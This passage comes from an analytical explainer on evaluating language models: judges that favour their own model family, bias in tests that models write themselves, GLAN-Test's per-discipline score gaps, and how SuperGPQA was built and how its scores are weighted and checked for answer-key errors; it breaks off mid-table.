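Each of the four judges favoured its own family, by between 3.4 and 8.4 points. The effect remained after Awuni and colleagues accounted for human verdicts. Familiarity may partly explain it, since the judges could predict text from their own family more easily. Adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%.

The bias varies by model. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models from their own families, while Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama also had the smallest bias in Awuni and colleagues' experiment.

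The problem extends to medicine, which accounts for much of GLAN-Test. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names offers little protection, since revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%.

### Tests written by a model

A model may write test questions that suit it, which can bias the test before anyone grades an answer. In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests in mathematics and language understanding, with answer keys, and gave every test to every model. They divided each model's accuracy by the group average and compared the result with the same ratio on a human-made test.

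On average, the ratio was higher by 0.103 on a model's own mathematics test and by 0.058 on its own language test. A model that matched the group average on the human test would therefore score about 10% above average on a mathematics test it had written.

Yuan and colleagues estimated how much of this bias came from each of three sources:

| Source of the bias | Mathematics | Language understanding |
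|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 67% | 80% |
| Choice of questions | 18% | 11% |
| Style of the questions | 15% | 9% |

Wrong answer keys matter most because a model that writes a wrong key tends to make the same mistake when it takes the test. GLAN-Test is open-ended and has no key, so GPT-4 decides what counts as correct as it grades. GPT-4 may accept a mistake that GLAN learned from GPT-3.5 Turbo if GPT-4 would make the same one. The choice and style of the questions could also help GLAN, since it was trained on millions of questions written by the same model.

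Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, measured how a model's rank changes when it writes the test and also judges the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote texts for translation, mostly from languages with little training data, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three then translated the texts. When an independent scoring program graded the translations, each model ranked between 0.09 and 0.24 places higher on its own test than on the others' tests, out of three places. When the model that wrote the test also judged the translations, the advantage grew to between 0.26 and 0.55 places, and each model ranked itself first.

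Xu, Agrawal and colleagues attribute much of this to repetitive writing. Texts by the same model resembled each other more than they resembled other models' texts, even when the topics differed and the prompt asked for variety. Selecting a more varied set of texts reduced the bias but did not remove it.

These figures can't be applied directly to English homework questions. Models write more varied text in languages they know well. The researchers also chose less common languages partly because all three models translate common ones almost perfectly, which makes bias hard to measure. However, they found the same kind of bias on general chat questions.

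### Which comparisons are most at risk

No experiment has reproduced GLAN's exact situation, in which GPT-4 wrote the questions and judged the answers, and a related model generated training data for one of the models being compared. The likely direction of the bias depends on which model GLAN is compared with.

WizardLM was also trained on outputs from ChatGPT, and Orca 2 was trained partly on outputs from GPT-4. If GPT-4 favors answers in the style of OpenAI's models, both should benefit too, Orca 2 perhaps more than GLAN. Mistral-7B-Instruct's connection to OpenAI's models is less clear, so this bias could account for more of GLAN's lead over it. When GLAN is compared with GPT-4, the judge's preference for its own answers works against GLAN. GLAN's training on this kind of homework question gives it an advantage over all three smaller models.

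Xu, Agrawal and colleagues consider rankings from a strong model's test reliable when the models differ greatly in quality. GLAN's average lead of 1.61 points over Orca 2 is therefore more reliable than its lead of 0.19 over WizardLM-13B, which even a modest bias could have produced.

Li, Sun and colleagues tested some remedies for biased judging on human-labelled comparisons involving models that had learned from GPT-4. Without a remedy, the rate at which GPT-4 wrongly favoured the related model was 17.8 points higher than the rate at which it wrongly favoured the opponent. Telling the judge to be impartial did not reduce the difference, which was 18.3 points, and asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 15.6. The best method estimated the judge's bias on similar examples set aside in advance and corrected for it, which reduced the difference to 7.3.

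Using several judges is another option, but the choice of judges matters. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families the judges came from altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally.

Yuan and colleagues recommend having several models write the questions. The models share topic ideas, reword each other's questions and help correct each other's answer keys. The method then gives more weight to the tests that agree best with the combined result. This raised the average correlation with human-made tests from 0.655 to 0.833.

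Checking GLAN's lead on GLAN-Test would take both new judges and new questions. Having judges from other companies regrade the existing answers would show how much the lead depends on having GPT-4 as the judge. But GLAN would still benefit from having trained on similar homework questions. To remove that advantage, someone would have to write new questions in the same 126 disciplines without using GLAN's syllabuses or an OpenAI model.

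## What GLAN-Test shows by field and by discipline

GPT-4, the judge for GLAN-Test, scored GLAN's answers above those of three other small models overall and below its own. GLAN's advantage over the small models is largest in mathematics and other subjects that involve calculation. In many other disciplines, including American history and radiology, at least one of the small models scored higher than GLAN. The models date from 2023 or early 2024, so the results don't show how current models would perform, but they illustrate well how a per-domain breakdown works.

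### How to read a score gap

For each opponent, Li and colleagues give GLAN's average score minus the opponent's:

| Field | Disciplines | Orca 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct | WizardLM 13B | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 20 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.02 | −0.62 |
| Social science | 10 | 1.22 | 0.21 | 0.09 | −0.63 |
| Natural science | 5 | 1.73 | 1.23 | 0.53 | −0.50 |
| Applied science | 53 | 1.58 | 0.32 | 0.08 | −0.58 |
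| Formal science | 4 | 3.87 | 2.48 | 2.32 | −0.55 |
| Manufacturing | 16 | 2.26 | 0.56 | 0.33 | −0.43 |
| Services | 15 | 1.82 | 0.23 | 0.09 | −0.50 |
| Agriculture | 3 | 1.20 | 0.46 | 0.13 | −0.33 |
| Overall | 126 | 1.61 | 0.43 | 0.19 | −0.55 |

A positive number means that GPT-4, scoring answers from 1 to 10, gave GLAN the higher average score. GLAN's overall lead of 0.19 points over WizardLM adds up to about 1,200 points across the 6,300 questions.

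Each discipline has 50 questions, so a few answers can noticeably change its average. In radiology, GLAN trails WizardLM by an average of 0.82 points per question, or 41 points in total. That gap could come from scoring one point lower on 41 questions, which would suggest slightly weaker answers throughout, or from scoring about eight points lower on five questions and the same on the rest, which would suggest a few complete failures.

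The gap between two models' average scores also doesn't measure how good their answers are. It is zero whether both models average 9 or both average 3. GLAN could therefore lead in a discipline where its answers are poor, if the other model's are worse.

The largest gap for any discipline is 4.69, so all the gaps could fit a ten-point scale. But the scale is as uncertain here as in the Evol-Instruct results, so it is safer to compare the gaps with each other than to read them as points out of ten.

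### How much of the lead comes from four disciplines

The overall lead is an average in which every discipline counts equally. For WizardLM, multiplying each field's gap by its number of disciplines gives

(20 × 0.02 + 10 × 0.09 + 5 × 0.53 + 53 × 0.08 + 4 × 2.32 + 16 × 0.33 + 15 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.13)/126 = 24.49/126 ≈ 0.19.

Formal science accounts for 38% of the lead (4 × 2.32 = 9.28 of the 24.49) but only 3% of the questions. Without it, the lead falls to about 0.12 (15.21/122). Weighting all eight fields equally instead raises the lead to about 0.45, because formal science then counts as much as the 53 applied disciplines combined.

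The table shows the same calculations for all four opponents. Everything below the first row is this reference's own calculation from the published gaps:

| | Orca 2 | Mistral Instruct | WizardLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disciplines count equally | 1.61 | 0.43 | 0.19 | −0.55 |
| Fields count equally | 1.81 | 0.72 | 0.45 | −0.52 |
| Without formal science | 1.54 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.55 |
| Formal science's share of the gap | 8% | 18% | 38% | 3% |

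The choice of weights can more than double the lead over WizardLM but hardly affects the gap to GPT-4. Weighting matters most when the overall gap is small and one field's gap differs greatly from the others.

GLAN comes out ahead of WizardLM under all of these choices. It leads in all eight fields, so it would stay ahead however the fields were weighted. Weighting the disciplines differently could put WizardLM ahead, since GLAN trails in many of them. For example, GLAN scores an average of 0.06 lower than WizardLM across the 32 medicine and health disciplines in the published list, counting veterinary medicine and nutrition. Someone choosing between the two models for a health service would have had no reason to prefer GLAN on this evidence.

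### From eight fields to single disciplines

Li and colleagues also publish the gaps by discipline. Their caption refers to 126 disciplines, but the table lists 123. One of the missing three may belong to formal science. The four listed disciplines that clearly belong to it (mathematics, applied mathematics, logic and computer science) have an average lead of 2.25 over WizardLM, slightly below the published 2.32 for the field.

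GLAN trails WizardLM in 51 of the 123 disciplines, or 41%. It trails Mistral Instruct in 27 and ties it in two, and it trails Orca 2 in six. It trails GPT-4 in every discipline except dentistry, where it leads by 0.01.

In 19 of the 51 disciplines where GLAN scores below WizardLM, the gap is less than 0.2, which is less than ten points over 50 questions and could easily be chance. Many of GLAN's leads are just as small, so 51 is only a rough count of the disciplines in which WizardLM was really better.

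GLAN's eight largest leads over WizardLM are all in technical disciplines: applied mathematics, mathematics, physics, computer science, logic, and electrical, chemical and mechanical engineering. In the other 115 disciplines, GPT-4 rated the two models about equally, with GLAN ahead by an average of 0.07. Leaving out the largest leads always lowers the average, but here the ones left out are all in technical disciplines.

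The field averages obscure large differences between disciplines, so it would be misleading to describe GLAN as good at science in general. In applied science, GLAN leads WizardLM by only 0.08 on average, but it leads by an average of 1.01 in five engineering disciplines on the list and trails slightly in medicine and health. In natural science, it leads by 2.05 in physics and 0.80 in chemistry but is within 0.1 of WizardLM in biology, astronomy and earth science.

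Calculation seems to better describe what these strengths have in common. GLAN is also well ahead of WizardLM in business (0.88) and economics (0.62), where many questions involve numbers, but behind it in political science (−0.31). Exceptions include GLAN's leads in music (1.07) and sociology (0.76).

The Evol-Instruct results partly fit this pattern, with GLAN leading WizardLM by 3.65 in physics but trailing it by 0.31 in history. This is only weak evidence for the pattern because each skill has so few instructions.

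### A different opponent gives a different pattern

GLAN's lead over Orca 2 ranges from 0.79 in the humanities to 3.87 in formal science, which suggests that it specializes in formal subjects. But its deficit to GPT-4 varies only from 0.33 to 0.63, so by that comparison it seems a little weaker in every field.

Both can be true if Orca 2 was especially weak in formal science. Adding GLAN's lead over Orca 2 to its deficit against GPT-4 puts Orca 2 about 4.4 points behind GPT-4 in formal science and 1.4 in the humanities. These figures are approximate because GPT-4 scored two answers at a time and may have scored the same GLAN answer differently depending on which model's answer it was paired with.

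The differences are even clearer in single disciplines:

| Discipline | Orca 2 | Mistral Instruct | WizardLM | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.69 | 3.81 | 2.73 | −0.61 |
| Physics | 3.15 | 2.67 | 2.05 | −0.73 |
| Mechanical engineering | 2.25 | 1.71 | 1.15 | −0.95 |
| Education industry | 2.19 | 0.40 | 0.56 | −1.33 |
| Housing | 4.04 | 0.15 | −0.22 | −0.62 |
| Theology | −0.38 | 0.37 | −0.45 | −0.54 |
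| Divinity | −0.34 | −0.17 | −0.48 | −0.89 |
| American history | −0.49 | −0.27 | −0.76 | −0.83 |
| Radiology | −0.17 | −0.19 | −0.82 | −0.62 |

GLAN's third-largest lead over Orca 2 is in housing, after mathematics and computer science. This probably reflects poor answers from Orca 2 rather than a particular strength of GLAN, which is about level with Mistral Instruct on housing and behind WizardLM.

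GLAN trails GPT-4 by more in education than in any other industry, though it leads all three small models there. Only two disciplines, television and ophthalmology, are among both the ten where GLAN trails WizardLM by the most and the ten where it trails GPT-4 by the most.

Li and colleagues name mathematics, physics, chemistry, computer science, electrical engineering, and mechanical engineering as disciplines in which GLAN is effective. Its average gap to GPT-4 in these six is −0.64, slightly wider than its overall gap of −0.55, so it is strong in them only compared with the other small models.

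The researchers also name American history, divinity and radiology as weaknesses. These are the only three disciplines on the list in which GLAN trails all three small models, so the judgment doesn't depend on one unusual model. But GLAN's deficit against GPT-4 in radiology is close to the overall average, so radiology doesn't stand out as a weakness in that comparison.

A pairwise breakdown measures only relative strength. Reporting each model's average score in every discipline would show whether a gap grew because GLAN did well or because its opponent did badly.

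### Why the gaps to GPT-4 are so even

GLAN's performance relative to GPT-4 may really have been about the same in every field. It learned from another OpenAI model, so it may have acquired a similar balance of strengths.

The gaps could also look more even than they are, for two reasons. Most questions may have been easy enough for both models to score highly, which would leave little room for large differences. GPT-4 may also have missed errors in GLAN's answers, particularly in mathematics, where it often accepted wrong answers when it had no reference solution.

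A comparison with the Evol-Instruct results supports the idea that the questions were easy:

| GLAN's overall gap to | Evol-Instruct set | GLAN-Test |
|---|---|---|
| Orca 2 | 2.24 | 1.61 |
| Mistral Instruct | 1.41 | 0.43 |
| WizardLM | 1.16 | 0.19 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −0.95 | not tested |
| GPT-4 | not tested | −0.55 |

GLAN's leads over all three small models are smaller on GLAN-Test than on the Evol-Instruct set, although it was trained on this kind of homework question and they were not. GLAN also scores closer to GPT-4 on GLAN-Test than it did to GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model, on the Evol-Instruct set. Easy textbook questions could explain both results, since the gaps would shrink if every model answered well. In that case, GLAN's training might still have helped, but the scores would hardly show it.

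The gap between GLAN and GPT-4 was much larger on other tests. On IFEval, under strict scoring, GLAN followed every constraint in 34.0% of prompts, compared with 77.1% for GPT-4. The half-point gap on GLAN-Test is therefore not a general measure of how close the two models were.

### GLAN before and after tuning

GLAN-Test has no results for the model from which GLAN started, Mistral 7B without instruction tuning. Li and colleagues do compare the two on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of 57 subjects from elementary to professional level, and on ARC, a set of school science questions with an easy part and a harder "challenge" part. They divide MMLU into four groups, one of which is STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics):

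| | Untuned Mistral | GLAN | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU: STEM | 52.0% | 60.1% | +8.1 |
| MMLU: humanities | 56.5% | 54.9% | −1.6 |
| MMLU: social sciences | 73.3% | 71.8% | −1.5 |
| MMLU: other, including business and health | 70.1% | 68.6% | −1.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 79.5% | 90.7% | +11.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.9% | 81.1% | +27.2 |

This breakdown gives each model's accuracy and shows that GLAN still did worse in STEM than in social sciences, despite its large gain. On GLAN-Test, formal science looks like GLAN's best field because the small models were so far behind.

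GLAN's advantage is in technical subjects on both tests. On MMLU, though, tuning on homework from all 126 disciplines raised the score in only one of the four subject groups. This would be expected if tuning adds little knowledge to what the model learned in pretraining.

### Do step-by-step answers explain the gain?

Li and colleagues suggest that GLAN improved in STEM because it had learned to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer, as GPT-3.5 Turbo does by default. Many STEM questions need several steps, while questions in the humanities and social sciences depend more on memory. The researchers suggest that writing out steps might even introduce errors in those fields.

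Independent evidence supports the first part of this explanation. In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) asked 14 models the same questions with and without instructions to reason step by step before answering, a method called chain of thought (CoT). Across 20 datasets, chain of thought helped substantially only with mathematics and formal logic.

They also split the MMLU questions by whether the question or the model's response contained an equals sign, a simple indicator of calculation. Questions where either one did accounted for as much as 95% of the total gain from step-by-step reasoning. On the rest, accuracy was almost identical with and without step-by-step reasoning.

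GLAN's entire 8-point rise in STEM could come from writing out its reasoning, without any new knowledge of science. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 56.5% on MMLU when it answered immediately and 60.5% with step-by-step reasoning. If that 4-point gain had come entirely from a quarter of the questions, accuracy on those questions would have risen by 16 points.

The same experiments fit the other results less well. On ARC-Challenge, step-by-step reasoning raised the Mistral model's accuracy only from 76.6% to 78.3%, far less than GLAN's 27-point gain. Sprague and colleagues also found no general harm on questions without calculation, so the small falls in the other three MMLU groups need a different explanation. Some business and health questions do involve calculation, so step-by-step reasoning should, if anything, have raised that group's score.

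### The scoring method changed as well

Li and colleagues scored GLAN by having it generate a response and then using a set of rules to extract the letter of its answer. Evaluators usually score untuned models like Mistral without a written response, counting whichever of the four options the model assigns the highest probability as its answer.

This difference may explain much of the gain on ARC-Challenge. Untuned Mistral scored 53.9%, while the Mistral model that Sprague and colleagues asked to answer immediately scored 76.6%. That model was probably instruction-tuned, which may account for part of the 23-point gap, but neither model was trained on GLAN's ten million homework questions. Most of GLAN's apparent improvement in school science could therefore come from being able to state an answer in the expected form.

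The contamination check by Li and colleagues also shows how much results can depend on the scoring method. GLAN predicted the text of the ARC-Challenge answers far worse than the other models did, with an average −log p of 4.03, compared with 2.32 for Mistral Instruct and 2.02 for LLaMA2-7B. But GLAN answered 81.1% of the same questions correctly when it could write a response, so a score based on probabilities might have made the tuning look harmful.

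On MMLU, the scoring method may have favoured the untuned model. The model's four group scores average 63.0%, higher than either result Sprague and colleagues obtained for their Mistral model. The falls of about 1.5 points could also come from responses in which the rules failed to find an answer letter. If such responses counted as wrong, a failure rate of 2% to 3% would be enough. But failures would probably have lowered the STEM score too, so they can't explain why only that group improved.

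In STEM, the 8-point rise combines the effect of tuning with the effect of being allowed to reason in writing, and the two are hard to separate. Untuned Mistral was scored by probabilities and could not write out a calculation, while GLAN could. A fair comparison would have both models answer the same questions with and without written reasoning, using a few worked examples to show the untuned model what to do.

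Step-by-step reasoning is also a poor explanation for GLAN's lead in mathematics on GLAN-Test. The test's questions are open-ended, so every model could write out its reasoning, and WizardLM had learned from ChatGPT's answers too. In an experiment by Sprague and colleagues that used open-ended tasks and a model judge, asking models to plan before answering helped only slightly.

A better starting model doesn't explain GLAN's lead over Mistral Instruct either, since both started from Mistral 7B. That lead is 3.81 in mathematics, larger than GLAN's lead over WizardLM. The difference must come mainly from the tuning or from how GPT-4 judged the answers. The tuning differed in the amount of data, the source of the answers and the kinds of question, and the breakdown can't show which of these was responsible.

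### From a low score to a reason

A breakdown like this is most useful for deciding where to look for weaknesses. A developer improving GLAN could start with radiology, American history and divinity, then check whether related disciplines have similar results. GLAN trails WizardLM in all four disciplines concerned with religion, by an average of 0.43, which is stronger evidence of a weakness than a gap in any one of them. But it leads Mistral Instruct by an average of 0.13 in the same four, so the developer should compare GLAN with several models before deciding that it needs more training on religion.

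To find out why a model is weak in a discipline, someone has to read the answers. The figure of −0.82 for radiology is compatible with several explanations. GPT-3.5 Turbo may have supplied poor training answers, or WizardLM, with 13 billion parameters to GLAN's 7 billion, may have held more medical facts. Model size can't be the whole reason, because GLAN also trails two models of its own size there. GPT-4 might have scored the other answers higher for their style or length, or some of its questions might have been faulty. A radiologist who read the 50 questions and the answers could tell most of these explanations apart.

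The breakdown also can't show whether GLAN's ability in one discipline carried over from another, because GLAN had trained on homework in all of them. Without results for untuned Mistral, readers can't tell whether tuning made its radiology answers better or worse.

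## SuperGPQA: exam questions in 285 graduate subjects

SuperGPQA contains 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 graduate subjects, from quantum mechanics to dance. Most began as problems in textbooks or on websites. A program scores the answers against a key, so the test needs no model judge. Each subject has at least 50 questions, the number GLAN-Test has in every discipline, but some have several hundred. Because of this imbalance, two reasonable ways of averaging the scores can rank two models in opposite orders.

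### From a textbook problem to ten options

Du, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *SuperGPQA*, set out to cover subjects that earlier tests had neglected, such as agriculture, light industry and services. More than 80 expert annotators took part. The work had six steps:

1. Experts, meaning people with a PhD or studying for one, chose the sources. They preferred textbook examples with worked solutions and saved a screenshot of each original.
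2. Students at leading Chinese universities translated the problems into English and turned them into multiple-choice questions.
3. A program removed badly formatted questions and near-duplicates.
4. Language models looked for other faults, such as missing information or a question that depends on a picture.
5. Experts rechecked suspicious questions with full access to the web, spending more than 30 minutes on each.
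6. The team removed some of the questions that models found easy.

One sample question is how much power a microwave oven uses if it draws 2 amps from a 120-volt outlet. The answer is 120 × 2 = 240 watts. The nine wrong options include 60 watts, which comes from dividing instead of multiplying. Questions have 4 to 10 options, 9.67 on average, so guessing gets a little over a tenth of them right.

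Language models suggested many of the wrong options, and Du and colleagues found that the students who checked them were not good at it. A supposedly wrong option can turn out to be correct, especially when the question asks which of several statements is true, so the team rewrote those questions in a standard form. Later checks caught other faults, such as a question that asked for the heat capacity of an iron cube without giving its mass and another about a musical example that was missing.

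### Wrong answers on exercise websites

At first, the students also chose the sources. Experts judged many of the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and the project wasted a significant part of its early funding on them.

Another mistake was relying on exercise websites, which publish problems with solutions. Some annotators, including experts, used these sites to confirm their answers, but some of the solutions were wrong, even ones the sites described as verified. Correcting the errors took a lot of time and money.

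GPT-4o, o1-mini and Gemini Flash often gave the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same faulty reasoning, probably because they had trained on those pages. If these errors had stayed in the answer key, models that had memorised them would have scored higher on those questions than models that solved them correctly.

Du and colleagues treat a question as highly suspicious when several models choose the same option and the answer key marks it wrong. Either the key is wrong or the models have memorised the same incorrect solution, and only someone who can solve the problem can tell which.

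### Thirteen disciplines of very different sizes

SuperGPQA uses the word "discipline" for its 13 broadest groups, such as medicine. It divides these into 72 fields and 285 subfields. A subfield, such as ophthalmology, is comparable to one of GLAN-Test's disciplines.

The table shows the size of each group, the share of its questions labelled hard, and the accuracy of two models from the original tests. One is OpenAI's o3-mini, a small model trained to reason at length before answering, which was run at its highest effort setting. The other is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a chat model.

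| Discipline | Questions | Hard | o3-mini-high | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 9,838 | 42.8% | 61.7% | 45.0% |
| Engineering | 7,892 | 31.1% | 56.4% | 47.6% |
| Medicine | 2,755 | 7.9% | 51.7% | 49.3% |
| Literature and arts | 1,676 | 0.7% | 39.4% | 50.4% |
| Economics | 873 | 5.4% | 54.1% | 56.6% |
| History | 674 | 0.4% | 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Law | 656 | 8.7% | 45.7% | 60.2% |
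| Management | 501 | 1.2% | 51.5% | 51.3% |
| Agronomy | 485 | 1.4% | 41.0% | 47.0% |
| Education | 484 | 0.2% | 46.3% | 53.7% |
| Philosophy | 347 | 7.8% | 51.0% | 52.5% |
| Military science | 205 | 2.0% | 46.3% | 59.5% |
| Sociology | 143 | 0.7% | 46.2% | 64.3% |

Du and colleagues give economics 314 questions in one table and 873 in another. Only 873 is consistent with the total of 26,529.

Science, engineering and medicine account for 77.2% of the questions. Du and colleagues say they collected a similar number of reference books for every subfield, but that more of the scientific and technical questions met their standards for quality and difficulty. About 110 of the 285 subfields have exactly 50 questions, the minimum, and physical chemistry has the most, with 706.

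### How the average changes the ranking

Du and colleagues published four overall scores for each model. They gave equal weight to every question, every subfield, every field or every discipline:

| What counts equally | Weight of science and engineering | o3-mini-high | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o3-mini's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 67% | 55.22% | 48.16% | +7.06 |
| Subfields | 59% | 54.94% | 51.38% | +3.56 |
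| Fields | 58% | 52.11% | 51.23% | +0.88 |
| Disciplines | 15% | 48.32% | 53.15% | −4.83 |

The o3-mini model leads by 7 points in the question-weighted average and trails by almost 5 when the 13 disciplines count equally. The reversal is too large to be due to chance, since each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points in the first row and 0.6 in the last.

The reversal comes mainly from science, which has 37% of the questions. o3-mini leads there by 16.7 points, and that lead contributes 6.2 points to its overall lead of 7.1. When disciplines count equally, it contributes only 1.3 points. Claude is ahead in nine of the 13 disciplines, and o3-mini's lead in management is a single question.

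As in GLAN-Test, weighting every subfield equally gives more total weight to subjects that the taxonomy divides more finely. Science and engineering contain 167 of the 285 subfields, including 20 in mathematics, while history has three.

The breakdown also shows differences that a science test would miss. OpenAI's o1 and the smaller o3-mini scored almost the same in science (61.76% and 61.72%), but in history o1 scored 60.98% and o3-mini 36.80%.

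### Why a low score may not mean a weak subject

Question difficulty varies by discipline, so a model that scores higher in law than in science does not necessarily know more about law. In science, 42.8% of the questions are hard and 15.2% are easy, whereas in education 62.8% are easy and only one of the 484 is hard.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Claude answered 59.0% of all easy questions correctly, 51.9% of medium ones and 30.0% of hard ones. If its accuracy depended only on difficulty, its expected score in science would be

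0.152 × 59.0 + 0.420 × 51.9 + 0.428 × 30.0 ≈ 44%,

and its expected score in education would be about 56%. Its actual scores were 45.0% and 53.7%. Difficulty alone could therefore explain why Claude seems weaker in science.

The calculation can't prove this, because 95% of the hard questions are in science or engineering. Claude's accuracy on hard questions is therefore mostly its accuracy on hard technical questions. Two-thirds of the science questions require calculation or formal reasoning, compared with 0.4% in education, so the questions in the two disciplines test different skills.

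o3-mini scored higher on questions labeled hard (56.2%) than on those labeled easy (53.1%), and did far better in science than in education. This may be because a small model that reasons well has more trouble recalling an obscure fact than doing a long calculation.

The records in Stanford AIMS Lab's *SuperGPQA* show whether each of 49 models answered each question correctly. Readers can use them to compare models on questions of similar difficulty within a discipline, or to weight the results to match their own needs.

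### Choosing questions by how models answer them

The team's filtering of questions also affects comparisons. Du and colleagues used seven models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 but not o3-mini, to find suspicious questions. They also removed some easy questions based on models' accuracy, which influenced the difficulty labels too, so a "hard" label partly reflects how difficult a question was for the models of early 2025.

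Filtering can put a model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A and B each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and 45 of those are the same questions. The builders then remove 20 questions at random from the 60 that A got right. On average, B also got 15 of those 20 right, so A is left with 40 correct answers out of 80, or 50%, and B with 45, or 56%.

SuperGPQA's filtering was less one-sided than this because it involved several models and human experts. DeepSeek-R1 still had the highest score, even though helping with the filtering may have put it at a disadvantage. But filtering may have removed more questions in some disciplines than in others, and Du and colleagues do not publish how many were removed from each.

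The sources could also favour some models. Du and colleagues suggest that models from Chinese companies did well partly because many of the questions come from Chinese textbooks. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 8.5 points in economics, but trailed it by 10.7 points in history and 8.1 in literature and arts.

The team also took some material from 15 existing test sets, including MMLU-Pro and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Tuning a model on MedQA's training questions may therefore also prepare it for the medical part of SuperGPQA.

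### What the results say about tuning

Du and colleagues tested several models before and after tuning. DeepSeek-V3's overall accuracy rose from 32.14% to 47.40%. One of their tables gives the score after tuning as 47.73%, but that repeats Gemini 2.0 Flash's score from the row above, and DeepSeek-V3's discipline scores average to 47.40%.

The breakdown shows that tuning had quite different effects on DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B:

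| | Qwen2.5-72B before | Qwen2.5-72B after | DeepSeek-V3 before | DeepSeek-V3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science | 29.4% | 39.3% | 30.1% | 48.3% |
| Engineering | 33.4% | 41.1% | 31.9% | 47.2% |
| Medicine | 43.1% | 45.7% | 34.7% | 46.1% |
| History | 31.3% | 30.7% | 30.1% | 47.2% |
| Education | 45.3% | 44.4% | 39.1% | 43.8% |
| Management | 43.5% | 42.3% | 37.3% | 48.5% |
| All questions | 34.3% | 40.8% | 32.1% | 47.4% |

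Qwen's gains were largest in science and engineering, and its scores fell slightly in five disciplines, including history and education. This resembles GLAN's results on MMLU, where tuning raised only the STEM score. DeepSeek-V3 improved in every discipline, including a 17-point gain in history.

However, the tuned and untuned models also received different prompts. Du and colleagues showed the untuned models five solved examples, all from physics or astronomy, but gave the tuned models only an instruction and the question. As with GLAN's gain on ARC-Challenge, some of the improvement may come from giving answers in the expected form.

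Some of the untuned scores look too low. Before tuning, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 25.2%, while the 70-billion-parameter version scored 27.2%. After tuning, the larger model led by 43.1% to 34.9%. It seems unlikely that the larger model had less knowledge before tuning, so the five-example prompt may have worked badly for it. The same problem could explain part of DeepSeek-V3's large gain.

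DeepSeek-R1 and R1-Zero were tested with the same prompt. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, but also used supervised fine-tuning for R1. R1 scored higher than R1-Zero when every question had equal weight (61.82% to 60.24%), but lower when every discipline had equal weight (59.95% to 60.99%).

Du and colleagues write that R1 did better than R1-Zero only in science and engineering. But in their tables, R1 is also ahead in agronomy, by 0.6 points (three questions), and tied in sociology. R1-Zero was ahead in the other nine disciplines, with its largest leads in education (5.8 points) and in literature and arts (4.4).

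Comparing R1 with R1-Zero doesn't establish that supervised tuning helped in technical subjects at the expense of others, because the models' training differed in several ways and only R1 helped to filter the questions. More importantly, neither comparison has a domain that is known to be absent from the tuning data, so neither is a clean test of generalisation.

### Scores in 2026 and possible errors in the key

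In the NeurIPS 2025 version of their paper, Du and colleagues report a top score of 63.56%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. LLM Stats, a website that collects test results, lists 71.6% for Alibaba's Qwen3.6 Plus and 70.4% for Qwen3.5-397B. Its ranking covers only 30 models, so stronger ones may be missing.

Technical failures can also distort a score. *Scientific Agents* (2026) reports results for 1,200 SuperGPQA questions under different system prompts, the general instructions a model receives before the question. The score was 54.0% in the baseline condition and 72.2% with a generic system prompt. But 335 baseline requests failed, compared with 14 for the generic prompt, and each failure scored zero. Among successful requests, accuracy was 74.9% in the baseline condition and 73.0% with the generic prompt, so failed requests account for the whole 18-point gap.

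By comparison, rewording the prompt has little effect. When Du and colleagues tried 24 versions of the prompt, the larger Qwen2.5 models' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points.

Errors in the answer key could also lower scores. Nobody seems to have published an independent audit of SuperGPQA, so the share of wrong answers in its key is unknown, but experience with other tests suggests that some remain. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* reported that up to 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a much simpler mathematics test, were flawed. After researchers corrected them, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third-lowest to second place.

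An error rate of 5% in SuperGPQA would mean about 1,300 faulty questions. These would probably affect the overall ranking less than errors in GSM8K do, because most strong models score close to 100% on GSM8K and a few errors can decide their order. But if the errors in SuperGPQA came from a few bad sources, they could be concentrated in particular subfields, some of which have only 50 questions.

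In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) provide a way to find candidates for an audit. They selected 50 questions from each of the 72 fields and had gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, answer each question 80 times at high effort. Its accuracy averaged 45.0% and ranged by field from 21.3% in aquaculture to 76.8% in mathematics.

The model never chose the keyed answer to 650 of the 3,600 questions. Guessing can't produce this result. With ten options, the chance of missing the right one in 80 independent guesses is

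0.9⁸⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

so a model that guessed every time would be expected to miss only about one of the 3,600 questions in all 80 attempts. On the 650 questions, gpt-oss-20b must have consistently favoured other options. It may have made the same mistake repeatedly, or the key may be wrong. An expert could start with the questions on which several different models agree on another answer, as Du and colleagues did when they built the test.

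### Compared with MMLU-Pro and R-Bench

Two other multiple-choice sets make different compromises between the number of subjects and the number of questions in each. *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU whose builders used models and experts to remove easy or faulty questions. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Bench*, collected problems from courses at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The figures for R-Bench cover its text-only questions:

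| | MMLU-Pro | R-Bench | SuperGPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
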